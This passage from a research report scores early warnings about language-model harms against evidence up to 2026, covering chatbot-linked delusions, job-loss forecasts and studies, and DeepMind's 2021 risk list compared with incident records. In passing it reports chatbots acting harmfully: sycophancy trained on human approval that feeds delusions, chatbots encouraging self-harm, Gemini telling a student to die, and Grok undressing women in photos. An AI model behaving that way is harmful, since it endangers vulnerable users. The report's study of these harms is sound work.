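Later cases closely resembled the patients Østergaard had imagined, including the grandiose inventor and the man who feels watched. He was also right that the chatbot's human manner would matter, since the most common theme in the reported delusions was the belief that the AI was conscious. He loses half a mark for mechanism because it remains untested whether the strain of talking to a machine that seems alive contributes to delusions, and because he did not identify the role of training on human approval. His advice that clinicians learn about chatbots and watch for them in their patients was sound in 2023, but the advice developers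 needed was in the papers on sycophancy.

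## Have the job-loss forecasts held up?

Job-loss forecasts should be among the easiest early warnings to check, because governments and payroll companies count jobs every month, whereas doctors find chatbot-linked delusions one patient at a time. But the most quoted numbers of 2023 measured which tasks a language model could speed up, and many readers took them as counts of people about to lose their jobs. Although there was no mass unemployment by December 2026, young Americans were finding fewer jobs in the occupations where chatbots are most useful, and the forecasters had not singled out young workers.

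### What the forecasters claimed

In 2021 the economist Daron Acemoglu argued that AI, as companies were then building it, was more likely to cause social harm than to deliver the promised gains. The harms he listed included inequality, suppressed wages and job losses. He was writing about AI in general, mostly systems that find patterns in large collections of data, not chatbots.

In March 2023 Eloundou and colleagues rated how exposed the tasks in about a thousand American occupations were to language models. They estimated that 80 per cent of workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and that 19 per cent had at least half. They gave no timetable for any effects on jobs.

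In the same month Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues, economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, published the most widely repeated estimate. They assumed that AI could automate 13 of 39 kinds of work activity, up to a fixed level of difficulty, such as that of working out the interest cost of financing a new building. They estimated that AI could do about a quarter of the work in the United States and Europe and 18 per cent worldwide, the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs.

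The word "equivalent" matters because if AI can do a quarter of the work of each of four people, it can do the equivalent of one full-time job, even though it can't do all of any one person's job. Hatzius and colleagues assumed, for illustration, that AI would replace people only in occupations where it could do at least half of the work. On that assumption, it would replace people in 7 per cent of American jobs, assist them in another 63 per cent and have no effect on the remaining 30 per cent. They expected most displaced workers to find other work.

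Three days later, *300 Million Jobs on AI Chopping Block?* (2023), from SHRM, an American association of personnel managers, reported that 300 million jobs "could be eliminated". The article added that new jobs had historically made up for those lost to automation, but anyone who read only the headline would have taken away a forecast that Goldman's economists never made.

The World Economic Forum asked more than 800 companies what they expected, and forecast that 83 million jobs would be lost and 69 million created by 2027, a net loss of about 2 per cent of the 673 million jobs in the data (Fox Business, *WEF survey says world will shed 14 million jobs by 2027*). This is barely a forecast about AI, though people often quote it as one. The companies blamed the losses mainly on slow growth, supply shortages and rising costs. The share that expected AI to create jobs was 25.6 percentage points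 higher than the share that expected it to destroy them. The companies expected jobs for bank tellers, postal clerks, cashiers, data entry clerks and secretaries to shrink most.

Human raters for Eloundou and colleagues judged 76.5 per cent of interpreters' and translators' tasks to be directly exposed, the highest share of any occupation, and 68.8 per cent of those done by poets, lyricists and creative writers. Eloundou and colleagues suggested that such jobs might become more precarious before they disappeared, for example if staff writers had to turn freelance. OpenAI had already reported some displacement among copywriters in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). In May 2023 the artist Molly Crabapple and the Center for Artistic Inquiry and Reporting published an open letter warning that image generators would leave only a small elite of illustrators in business.

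On total employment, the sceptics included Weidinger and colleagues, who had thought widespread unemployment unlikely in the short to medium term.

### Working out the exposure of one occupation

Eloundou and colleagues put every task into one of three classes:

- E0: a language model saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.
- E1: a chatbot alone could at least halve the time the task takes, with no loss of quality.
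- E2: a chatbot alone could not do that, but software built on top of the model could.

Their main measure of an occupation's exposure is

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

where E1 and E2 stand for the shares of the occupation's tasks in those classes. Tasks that need extra software count half because somebody still has to build the software and pay for it. Core tasks have twice the weight of supplementary ones.

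Take a letting agent, with an invented list of tasks and ratings:

| Task | Weight | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Write advertisements for flats | 2 | E1 |
| Answer written enquiries | 2 | E1 |
| Check applicants' references against records | 2 | E2 |
| Show people round flats | 2 | E0 |
| Update the accounts | 1 | E2 |
| Inspect flats for damage | 1 | E0 |

The weights add up to 10. E1 tasks account for 4 of the 10 and E2 tasks for 3, so β = 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. The letting agent is 55 per cent exposed and would be among the 19 per cent of workers with at least half their tasks affected.

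The half weight greatly affects the published totals. Human raters put 3 per cent of American workers in occupations with more than half their tasks exposed if only E1 tasks count, and 49 per cent if E2 tasks count in full. Most of the exposure in the 2023 headlines therefore depended on software that did not yet exist.

The ratings are rough. The raters knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations, and many had to judge work they had never done. When GPT-4 rated the same occupations, it agreed with the human raters about two-thirds of the time on this measure. Barbers were rated fairly exposed, which Eloundou and colleagues called curious.

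### Why an exposed worker may keep the job

Suppose the letting agent's 40-hour week is divided in proportion to the weights, with 16 hours on E1 tasks, 12 on E2 tasks and 12 on the rest, which includes showing people round flats. Once the software exists and every exposed task takes half as long, the same work takes 8 + 6 + 12 = 26 hours, or 35 per cent less time.

What happens to the number of agents depends on how much work customers want:

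L = Q × h / H

If the hours needed for each unit of work fall by 35 per cent and each person works the same hours as before, employment stays the same only if customers buy 54 per cent more work, since 1 / 0.65 is about 1.54. A letting agency and a software firm could both have 55 per cent exposure but see different changes in employment. Cheaper letting agents will not create many more flats to let, so the agency would probably end up with fewer staff. The software firm might well find enough new customers to keep its staff once its prices fell.

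In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed Danish workers and found that 85 per cent of chatbot users had spent the time they saved on other tasks in their jobs. Some had taken on new tasks, such as checking a chatbot's output or writing rules for its use. About 17 per cent of users reported new tasks where the employer had promoted chatbots, compared with about 8 per cent where it had not.

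Hatzius and colleagues also found that productivity took off about 20 years after the invention of the electric motor and the personal computer, when roughly half of American businesses had adopted each one. Their estimates for AI cover the ten years after a similar point in its adoption, so they would have expected a weak effect in 2026.

### Freelancers felt it first

The earliest evidence on job losses came from freelance websites. Clients there can stop buying articles at any time, whereas a company that employs a writer has to dismiss somebody to save the salary.

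Hui, Reshef and Zhou, in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed freelancers on a large platform before and after ChatGPT's release. Freelancers in the most affected fields, such as writing and editing, saw their monthly jobs fall by about 2 per cent and their earnings by about 5 per cent relative to those in less affected fields. A good track record did not protect them. In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu counted the jobs that clients advertised on another large marketplace. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, advertisements for writing and coding had fallen 21 per cent relative to those for manual-intensive work. Advertisements for image creation fell 17 per cent after image generators became available.

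The estimates of 2 and 21 per cent differ partly because the researchers counted different things. If discouraged freelancers leave a platform, those who remain share the work, so each can lose little even when the total falls a lot. Both studies cover only the first months after the launch, when models were much weaker than today's, and some clients may have taken their business elsewhere. The studies are still the best evidence from the period for the warnings about writers and illustrators. They are weak evidence about the labour market as a whole, because few people make their living on these websites.

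### The gap among young Americans

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, which runs payroll for many American employers, to follow between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month up to June 2026. They included only firms that stayed in the data throughout, and sorted occupations into five groups by the exposure ratings of Eloundou and colleagues.

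Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. The same calculation with data to July 2025 gave a shortfall of 15 per cent, so the gap has widened.

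Older workers show no similar pattern. This table gives the percentage-point difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for each age group, based on a sample of firms with records going back to 2018.

| Age | Difference | Difference after allowing for the share of graduates |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | −9.1 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −4.5 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −1.5 |
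| 35–40 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | 0.0 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −2.9 |

Only the two figures for the youngest group are clearly more than statistical noise, and the second of those only just.

The cause is that employers are hiring fewer newcomers. Young people in exposed occupations are leaving or losing their jobs less often than in 2022, and this rate has fallen at least as much for them as for other young people. Base pay has barely changed for anyone.

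Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of what people ask Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to separate occupations where users mostly hand tasks over to the model from those where they mostly work with it. Employment of young workers fell in the first group but not in the second. Employment of workers over 40 grew somewhat faster in the second group. This pattern is the best sign that AI plays a part, because a general slump in office work should not vary with how people use a chatbot.

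These findings do not amount to a national loss of jobs. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still rose by about 4 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for the whole sample.

### What the Danish records show

Humlum and Vestergaard had data on who uses a chatbot, which the American payroll data lack. In late 2024 they worked with Denmark's statistics office to survey 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. The workers were in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, journalists, office clerks and customer support staff. The researchers linked the answers to official records of pay, hours and jobs.

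They then compared adopters with similar non-adopters before and after ChatGPT arrived, which cancels out any trend common to both groups. The remaining difference associated with adoption was close to zero. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, the data ruled out an average effect of more than 2 per cent in either direction on earnings or hours, even for people who used a chatbot every day. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots hired and lost staff, including young workers, at the same rate as those that did not.

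People did use the technology, despite the low numbers. Where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied their own and trained staff, 93 per cent of workers had used one on the job, and 19 per cent said they saved more than an hour a day. Adopters were also more likely to have changed occupation, often moving into office support or IT support. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, but too few people switched to noticeably raise the average.

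Denmark, too, has fewer young people in exposed occupations than before. The decline was just as steep at employers that had not adopted chatbots.

### Why the studies disagree

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare exposed occupations with unexposed ones, whereas Humlum and Vestergaard compare chatbot users with non-users within exposed occupations. Both can be right. Suppose the number of young office clerks falls 10 per cent both at firms with chatbots and at firms without them, while the number of young electricians stays the same. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' method would show a 10 per cent loss, and Humlum and Vestergaard's would show none.

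Such a result could mean that something unrelated to chatbots hit office clerks everywhere. It could also mean that AI changed the whole trade, because firms without chatbots lost customers to firms with them, or put off hiring because they expected to buy the software soon. The Danish comparison cannot detect this second kind of effect. It is also blurred because about 40 per cent of workers had used chatbots on the job even where their employer did nothing to promote them.

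The dates differ as well. The Danish records stop in December 2024, and a good part of the American gap opened after that.

Interest rates are the most popular rival explanation. The US central bank began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, and more expensive borrowing makes companies cautious about hiring. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the three American economists replied that existing evidence does not make rates a good explanation for a fall concentrated among beginners. Their later figures support this, since allowing for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates only narrows the gap for the youngest workers from 17.9 points to 17.8. The sensitivity measure predates 2020, though, and mostly reflects industries that make physical goods, so it may understate how much the rises affected office work. The stronger evidence against the interest-rate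 explanation is that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked.

The pandemic is harder to rule out as an explanation. Exposed occupations boomed in 2020, when office staff could work from home. Their lead over unexposed ones grew by about 13 points and then shrank by about 30. The end of the boom accounts for the first 13 points of that fall but not the other 17, which took exposed occupations well below their relative position in 2018 and 2019.

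Education is the most serious difficulty. As the table shows, allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap. Exposed jobs are largely graduate jobs, so the data would look much the same if employers had lost interest in new graduates, perhaps because their schooling suffered during the pandemic. But if chatbots replace the book knowledge that graduates bring, allowing for education removes part of the effect the researchers are looking for. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures as the ends of a range, which seems right.

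The payroll sample may also exaggerate the gap between the most and least exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024 that gap was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in the government's American Community Survey, where the margin of error includes zero. ADP's firms are larger than average. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, not causal. At most, the evidence shows that entry-level hiring in exposed occupations has fallen and that AI is probably one of the reasons. How much of the decline AI caused is unknown.

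### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that helps dismissed employees find new work, counts the job cuts that companies announce and the reasons they give. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from a Chinese financial news site, reports that employers blamed AI for 20,992 cuts in November 2026, or 28 per cent of that month's total. They blamed it for 142,393 between January and November, 160 per cent more than a year earlier, and for 214,218 since the firm began counting AI-related cuts in 2023.

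Other figures from the same firm are less alarming. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, counts 692,510 announced cuts up to November, 41 per cent fewer than in the same months of 2025. Much of the fall was in government, where cuts dropped by 92 per cent from an exceptional level, but cuts in the rest of the economy also fell by roughly a quarter. Companies' hiring plans were up 36 per cent. National unemployment was 4.1 per cent in October, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), about half a point higher than when ChatGPT came out. Roughly 160 million Americans are in work, so the cuts blamed on AI in 2026 amount to less than one job in a thousand.

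The reasons companies give are weak evidence. A chief executive who has hired too many people, or whose sales are falling, can make job cuts look better to investors by crediting automation. The count is also erratic, since November's figure was more than 16 times October's. Some of the cuts it includes are years away. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports a sensible test from Challenger and the labour-data company Lightcast, that a plan that attributes cuts to AI should name the work AI changes.

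The count could also be too low, because a company can stop recruiting trainees without announcing it, and the payroll data show the change in recruitment. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California.

Until November, layoff announcements that mentioned AI came mostly from technology companies. That month, insurers and consumer goods makers also began citing it. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts, the most Challenger has ever recorded for them in a month. If this continues through 2027, the layoff figures will become stronger evidence for the forecasts.

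### Totals, occupations, ages and dates

Those who expected little change in the total number of jobs have been right so far. Employment in exposed occupations has grown, unemployment is low and Danish earnings have not moved. This counts against the popular reading of Goldman's estimate, but not against the estimate itself, which referred to a later decade.

The exposure ratings that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023 did quite well at anticipating which kinds of work would be affected. American researchers later used them to find the occupations where employment of young workers fell. About 60 per cent of occupations in the least exposed group gained young workers after 2022, compared with about 30 per cent in the most exposed group. This pattern was not obvious in advance, because earlier thinking about automation had pointed towards routine and manual jobs. The ratings were much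 less useful for workers over 30, whose employment hardly varied with exposure.

None of the forecasts singled out beginners. Eloundou and colleagues broke down exposure by wage, education, training and required preparation, but not by age or experience. They found that jobs needing two to four years' preparation were more exposed than jobs needing a few months, which suggests possible trouble for graduates but doesn't separate new graduates from experienced ones. Goldman's economists divided workers by industry, and the World Economic Forum divided them by role.

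A firm whose senior staff can get first drafts from a chatbot may see less need to hire juniors to write them, even if a chatbot would have improved the juniors' work. A reader in 2023 could easily have expected beginners to benefit, because experiments at the time found that chatbots helped the least experienced workers most.

The forecast of job losses among beginners came in 2025, after the decline had begun. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years.

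Several of the forecasts have not yet reached their deadlines. The World Economic Forum's ends in 2027. Even if its figure of 14 million proves accurate, it will be hard to say how much AI had to do with it, because the companies named so many other causes. Amodei's extends to 2030, though an unemployment rate of 4.1 per cent already rules out the shortest version of his forecast. Goldman's ten-year period has no fixed end. It would end in 2037, for example, if half of American businesses had adopted the technology by 2027.

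### The marks

| Claim | Kind | Mechanism | Size | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2021: AI will suppress wages and destroy jobs | Cannot yet tell | Cannot yet tell | None given | None given |
| Weidinger and colleagues (sceptics on this point), 2021: widespread unemployment is unlikely in the short to medium term | Right | Cannot yet tell | Right | Right |
| Eloundou and colleagues, 2023: language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of 80 per cent of workers | Right | Partly right | Cannot yet tell | None given |
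| Hatzius and colleagues, 2023: AI could replace 7 per cent of American jobs and assist 63 per cent | Partly right | Cannot yet tell | Cannot yet tell | Cannot yet tell |
| World Economic Forum, 2023: 14 million fewer jobs by 2027 | Cannot yet tell | Cannot yet tell | Cannot yet tell | Cannot yet tell |
| Writers and illustrators, 2023: AI will take their paid work | Right | Right | Cannot yet tell | None given |

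Acemoglu's warning might still prove correct. But there is no sign of it in base pay, and the only possible sign of job destruction is the shortfall in entry-level hiring, whose cause is disputed.

Weidinger and colleagues were right about the size and timing of job losses, since five years is a fair reading of "short to medium term". It is not yet clear whether work is splitting, as they predicted, into a few good jobs and many dull ones. Danish workers report new tasks checking a chatbot's output, but nobody has shown that these tasks have made their jobs worse.

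Eloundou and colleagues were right that language models would reach most kinds of office work. They lose half a mark for mechanism because their definition of exposure requires software to halve the time a task takes, and only a minority of Danish workers reported saving more than an hour a day, even where employers did most to help. Their forecast can't be marked for size because the 80 per cent figure describes what software could do, which employment records don't measure.

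As far as anyone can tell in 2026, Hatzius and colleagues were right that AI would mostly assist people. We won't know until the 2030s whether it will also replace one American job in fourteen.

The freelance studies support the warnings about writers and illustrators on both the kind of harm and how it would happen, since clients did buy less once software could do the work. Crabapple's prediction that only an elite would survive in illustration goes far beyond the evidence of a 17 per cent fall in advertisements on one website.

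## What did the most complete early list get right, and what did it leave out?

Scoring a whole list of warnings helps avoid picking out only the ones that came true. The most complete early list is the 21 risks that Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind described in December 2021. Earlier sections have already assessed several of them, including the warnings about false answers, effects on jobs and reliance on chatbots.

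### How DeepMind made the list

The team started in autumn 2020, a few months after GPT-3 came out, and finished in summer 2021. They collected risks from research in AI ethics, AI safety, race and gender studies, and linguistics, as well as from news reports and civil society groups, then added some from their own experience. They hadn't yet worked with the communities the harms would affect, and listed that as a next step.

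"Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models" sorts 21 risks into six areas: discrimination and toxicity, information hazards (harm from true information, such as a leaked secret), misinformation, malicious uses, harms from talking with a machine, and the wider effects on jobs, access and the environment. For 17 of the risks, it includes a short invented exchange between a user and a model.

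The team also labelled 11 of the risks "observed", meaning that researchers had already documented the problem, and the other ten "anticipated", meaning that someone still had to find out how likely the problem was. A risk could be labelled "observed" without any known victim. The example for harm from bad medical advice was a test in which medical practitioners asked a GPT-3 chatbot whether an invented patient should die by suicide, and it agreed. The evidence for leading users into unethical acts was that models did badly on tests of moral judgement.

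The exclusions affect how the list should be scored. DeepMind's team left out models that handle images or sound, abilities they thought were several years away, risks specific to one application, and most harms from building a model rather than running it. The last exclusion covers the poor treatment of workers who label data. Gebru later regretted missing these workers, whereas DeepMind's team knew about them and left them out on purpose. The team also expected to have missed risks that would only become clear over time.

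### The 21 risks in December 2026

The list gives no sizes or dates for the harms, so the marks below show only whether each kind of harm has affected people outside a test.

| Area | Risk | Label in 2021 | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Stereotypes and unfair discrimination | Observed | Right |
| | Norms that exclude people, such as a narrow idea of a family | Observed | Cannot yet tell |
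| | Toxic language | Observed | Right |
| | Weaker performance for some languages and groups | Observed | Cannot yet tell |
| Information hazards | Leaking private information | Observed | Right |
| | Correctly guessing private facts | Anticipated | Cannot yet tell |
| | Revealing dangerous or secret information | Anticipated | Partly right: some chatbots have facilitated self-harm |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information | Observed | Right |
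| | Harm from bad advice, as in medicine or law | Observed | Right |
| | Leading users into unethical or illegal acts | Observed | Partly right: encouragement is easier to document than acts |
| Malicious uses | Cheaper disinformation | Anticipated | Right: propagandists use the models, with no measured effect on votes |
| | Fraud and scams | Anticipated | Right |
| | Code for cyberattacks or weapons | Anticipated | Partly right |
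| | Surveillance and censorship | Anticipated | Cannot yet tell |
| Conversation | Treating chatbots as human and relying on them too much | Anticipated | Right |
| | Exploiting users' trust to get private information | Anticipated | Cannot yet tell |
| | Stereotypes in a chatbot's persona | Observed | Cannot yet tell |
| Jobs, access and environment | Environmental cost of running models | Observed | Right |
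| | More inequality and worse jobs | Anticipated | Cannot yet tell |
| | Undermining creative work | Anticipated | Right: clients bought less freelance writing |
| | Unequal access to the benefits | Observed | Partly right |

That makes ten right, four partly right, seven undecided and none wrong. Having none wrong is a small achievement, since the list covers only what could happen. Of the ten anticipated risks, which are a better test of foresight, four are right, two are partly right and four are undecided.

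One of the partly right entries deserves more credit than it has received. Before Marcus forecast a death, the team described, under information hazards, a model that truthfully answers a question about suicide methods when it should suggest a helpline. Chat logs have since shown chatbots encouraging or facilitating self-harm.

### Fraud, malicious code and surveillance

Weidinger and colleagues noticed that sending a million scam emails already cost almost nothing, so cheaper writing would save a fraudster little. The expensive part was the conversation that followed, which a person had to conduct. If 1,000 people reply, ten of them eventually pay, and an operator spends 20 minutes on each reply, the work takes 333 hours, or 33 per victim. If a chatbot handles the early exchanges and passes on only the 100 most trusting people, the operators need 33 hours, or about three per victim. The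 scam network with the AI receptionist worked this way.

The records of AI incidents contain a lot of fraud too. *Whose Risks Count?* puts 43 per cent of its 9,001 incidents under malicious use, which also includes propaganda and cyberattacks. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) sorts 869 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public archive of news reports, and puts 15 per cent under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. As defined in *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), that category also includes plagiarism and humiliating sexual images.

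Some large thefts used synthetic voices and faces, which DeepMind's team had excluded. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) reports that in 2024 a finance employee at the engineering firm Arup approved payments of $25 million after joining a video call on which everyone else was a deepfake.

Fraudsters' conversations suggest a smaller role for AI. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) searched Dread, a dark-web forum, for 32 AI-related expressions. "ChatGPT" appeared 375 times. In discussions of technique, 286 entries (0.17 per cent) matched an AI term, and 58 of those were older than ChatGPT. People can use a tool without discussing it, so these counts are only a hint of how large a role AI plays in fraud.

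The evidence on malicious code is thinner. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) repeats a claim by the security company CrowdStrike that attacks by adversaries who use AI rose 89 per cent in a year. The figure doesn't show how often a model wrote the harmful code, because an attacker can also use AI for tasks such as translating a phishing email. CrowdStrike also has a commercial interest in the figure, since it sells protection against such attacks.

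On surveillance, DeepMind's team imagined a government using a model to read enormous amounts of text and flag criticism, work that once took many analysts. The nearest known case, the Chinese campaign that got dissidents' accounts suspended by filing false complaints, used a different method. Governments have good reason to keep quiet about a system like the one the team imagined.

### Bias, privacy, energy and access

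In 2021 most of the evidence of bias came from tests. In one, GPT-3 linked "Muslim" with "terrorist" 23 per cent of the time. Rao and colleagues put 27 per cent of their incidents under discrimination and toxicity, more than under any other heading. Many of these incidents, such as a Google image search in which the first female "CEO" was a Barbie doll, did not involve chatbots. Some did, including one in November 2024 in which Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die.

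Such cases do not seem to be becoming rarer. Among incidents involving companies that file with the American financial regulator, *Whose Risks Count?* lists 141 before 2024 in which discriminatory or toxic output demeaned a group or society at large, and 62 since. That is about 18 a year before 2024 and 23 a year since.

Privacy leaks had already harmed people when DeepMind's team was writing. Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot, had disclosed names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data, and its maker was later fined for collecting users' data without consent. Researchers had also estimated that at least 0.1 per cent of the passages GPT-2 produced were copied word for word from its training text. Rao and colleagues put 7 per cent of incidents under privacy and only 1 per cent under attacks on AI systems, although the two get equal space in the research literature. This evidence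 doesn't show whether chatbots correctly guess private facts about people, which is a separate entry on the list.

Weaker performance in some languages hardly appears in such records. DeepMind's team noted that nobody had systematically built labelled training data for Javanese, which more than 80 million people speak. A Javanese speaker who gets a poor answer has no event to report, and the databases draw more on English-language news. A chatbot's narrow idea of a family or its submissive female persona also gives users no event to report. "Cannot yet tell" therefore reflects how people collect evidence as much as the harm itself.

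Electricity use isn't an incident either. When DeepMind's team was writing, Amazon had said that running models accounted for 90 per cent of the demand for machine learning in the cloud, and the chip maker Nvidia had put the figure at 80 to 90 per cent of the total workload. The team concluded that running language models would probably harm the environment more than training them. They also warned that cheaper training could undo any savings by letting companies build bigger models. Chatbots are now in mass use, so the team identified the right kind of harm, but they gave no quantity that anyone could check.

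They expected the benefits to go mostly to people with good hardware, internet connections and skills. Free access to ChatGPT removed part of that barrier, so the prediction is marked only partly right. But people who pay still get better answers, as the test of ChatGPT with psychotic messages showed.

### Coverage without priorities

DeepMind's list was broader than average, which makes people less likely to overlook a risk. Slattery and colleagues compared 74 lists of AI risks, nearly all published after 2020, and sorted their contents into 24 types. The average list touched on eight types, while DeepMind's touches on about 14 by a rough match. The comparison slightly favors DeepMind's list because Slattery and colleagues built their types by extending its categories.

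Coverage alone doesn't tell anyone where to start. Suppose that a company in 2021 could afford to work on five of the 21 risks. The number of possible choices was

21! / (5! × 16!) = 20,349

and nothing in the list favoured one over another. The labels were the nearest thing to a ranking, and they would have misled a company that treated "observed" as "urgent". It would have worked on the gender of its chatbot's persona before it worked on scams, propaganda or anxious users looking for a therapist.

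The list is most useful where it does compare risks, as when it ranks a spread of dull, badly paid work above mass unemployment. Readers could test such a claim against evidence and act on it.

The field still has this problem. Slattery and colleagues have gathered 1,725 risks but acknowledge that their database doesn't record how likely or how severe each one is. In DeepMind's defence, any ranking in 2021 would have been largely guesswork, and a confident but wrong ranking might have done more damage than no ranking.

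### What OpenAI found when it did set priorities

In March 2022, OpenAI reported that it had first built its rules and abuse detection around misleading political content and malware. It then stopped hundreds of people and groups trying to misuse GPT-3, and found that misuse "often comes in different forms than we feared most". Its examples were spam promoting dubious medical products and users who had the model act out racist fantasies.

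One early safeguard had failed because OpenAI misjudged the threat. Past influence operations had employed people to write long misleading articles, so the company limited how much text its model could produce at a time. In a pilot that allowed longer texts, it found that the limits made little difference to how often users broke its rules. It came to think that short posts amplifying misleading material might be the greater risk.

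DeepMind's list, published three months earlier, would have helped only a little. It includes toxic language, but as something a model produces by accident because of its training data, even after an innocent prompt. OpenAI had found users who wanted toxic language. Cleaning up the training data addresses the accidental kind, but a company also has to refuse or monitor users who ask for it. The medical spam is related to DeepMind's entries for fraud and false medical information, but neither describes it.

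OpenAI's account has limits too. It did not give figures for each kind of misuse. OpenAI had also reviewed developers before letting them use GPT-3, so a careful state-backed propagandist might well have gone elsewhere.

### Harms the list missed or mentioned in passing

#### Sexualised images

DeepMind's team left out images and said that models combining text with pictures needed their own assessment. That was reasonable for a text generator, but not once companies built image tools into their chatbots. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X had its chatbot, Grok, digitally undress real women in photographs.

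Most documented cases involve dedicated apps. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how pupils in Almendralejo, Spain, used one in 2023 to make nude images of female classmates from ordinary photographs. The girls had never used the app, so no safeguard aimed at its users could have protected them. Raza reports that a similar scandal in South Korea in 2024 reached more than 500 schools and that more than 80 per cent of the identified suspects were minors. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, assessed 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025.

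People outside DeepMind had plenty of warning about deepfakes. The word comes from a Reddit user who posted face-swapped pornography in late 2017. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron wrote about the threat to privacy in 2019, though their examples were mostly public figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a June 2023 FBI alert about criminals who turn people's photographs into explicit images to extort them.

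Researchers nevertheless concentrated on politicians. Raza sorted 438 papers on detecting deepfakes and found that 389 addressed a specific threat. Of these, 71 per cent were about video of public figures, and one paper was about intimate images of private people.

#### Homework

The list mentions cheating in one sentence, at the end of a passage on impersonation, warning that people may pass off a model's text as their own in an exam. The GPT-3 paper had already named fraudulent academic essays as a possible misuse in 2020. Neither warning prepared schools for ChatGPT. New York City blocked it on its schools' devices and networks in January 2023, about five weeks after the launch, and officials there and elsewhere have argued over bans ever since.

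Both warnings treated cheating as a problem of dishonesty. The better-documented harm is to the cheater's own learning, as in the Turkish mathematics experiment. OpenAI warned of the risk to skills in March 2023, after the first bans.

#### Children

DeepMind's list mentions children mainly as one of the groups whose way of speaking a model may handle badly. The team did not foresee that children would heavily use chatbots as companions or tutors. Yet UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, argued in guidance published the same year that rules for AI should reflect how children develop and whom they depend on.

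Jiao and colleagues explain why a list written with adults in mind is inadequate for children. Children are easier to persuade, tend to trust anything presented as a tutor, and often haven't accepted the terms or chosen the settings. In 1,331 reported incidents involving minors, the researchers traced the harm more often to misuse, weak governance or the setting in which the system was deployed than to a defect in the model. Their coders agreed only moderately on these causes, and some cases didn't involve chatbots. In one, a school's weapons detector mistook a bag of crisps for a gun and police handcuffed the pupil.

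#### Mass-produced text

Nothing on the list quite describes an internet full of bland, cheaply produced writing. The nearest entries are the warning about creative work and a remark that models might make culture more uniform and then learn from their own output. OpenAI came closer in its 2022 report, where it noted that fully automated copywriting could be good for the people selling content and bad for the information ecosystem.

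The amount of this text is hard to establish. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that up to 8 per cent of papers submitted for peer review may contain substantial AI-generated content, but such papers can still be sound.

Sycophancy is missing as well, apart from a passing mention of chatbots that go along with a user's stereotypes.

### Checking the list against reported incidents

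A count of real cases might rank the risks if the list can't. Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to *The Watchtower Imperative*. The total depends heavily on who collects the cases. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counts 1,366 incidents in the AI Incident Database by March 2026, while *Whose Risks Count?* reaches 9,001 by adding two other collections, one of which groups news stories from around the world. Some definitions include harm that might have happened and others don't, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026).

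Rao and colleagues compared the risks researchers write about with the incidents the press reports. The table adds the share of DeepMind's 21 entries that fall under each heading.

| Heading | DeepMind's 21 risks | Risks in the research literature | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 19% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 14% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 14% | 12% | 8% |
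| Jobs, inequality and environment | 19% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of control | 10% | 7% | 2% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that researchers have neglected malicious use and misinformation, but DeepMind's team neglected them less than most. The match in the first two rows is partly luck, though, because the number of entries under a heading depends on how finely the list's writers divided it.

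The last row shows why incident counts are a poor way to rank harms. Two per cent of 869 incidents is about 17 cases, while OpenAI's own figures imply that something like a million people a week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. A theft of $25 million makes the news the same day, but a person who slowly stops seeing friends probably never will. Rao and colleagues likewise note that harms to society take longer to appear and are harder to trace, and they think researchers are justified in paying attention to them.

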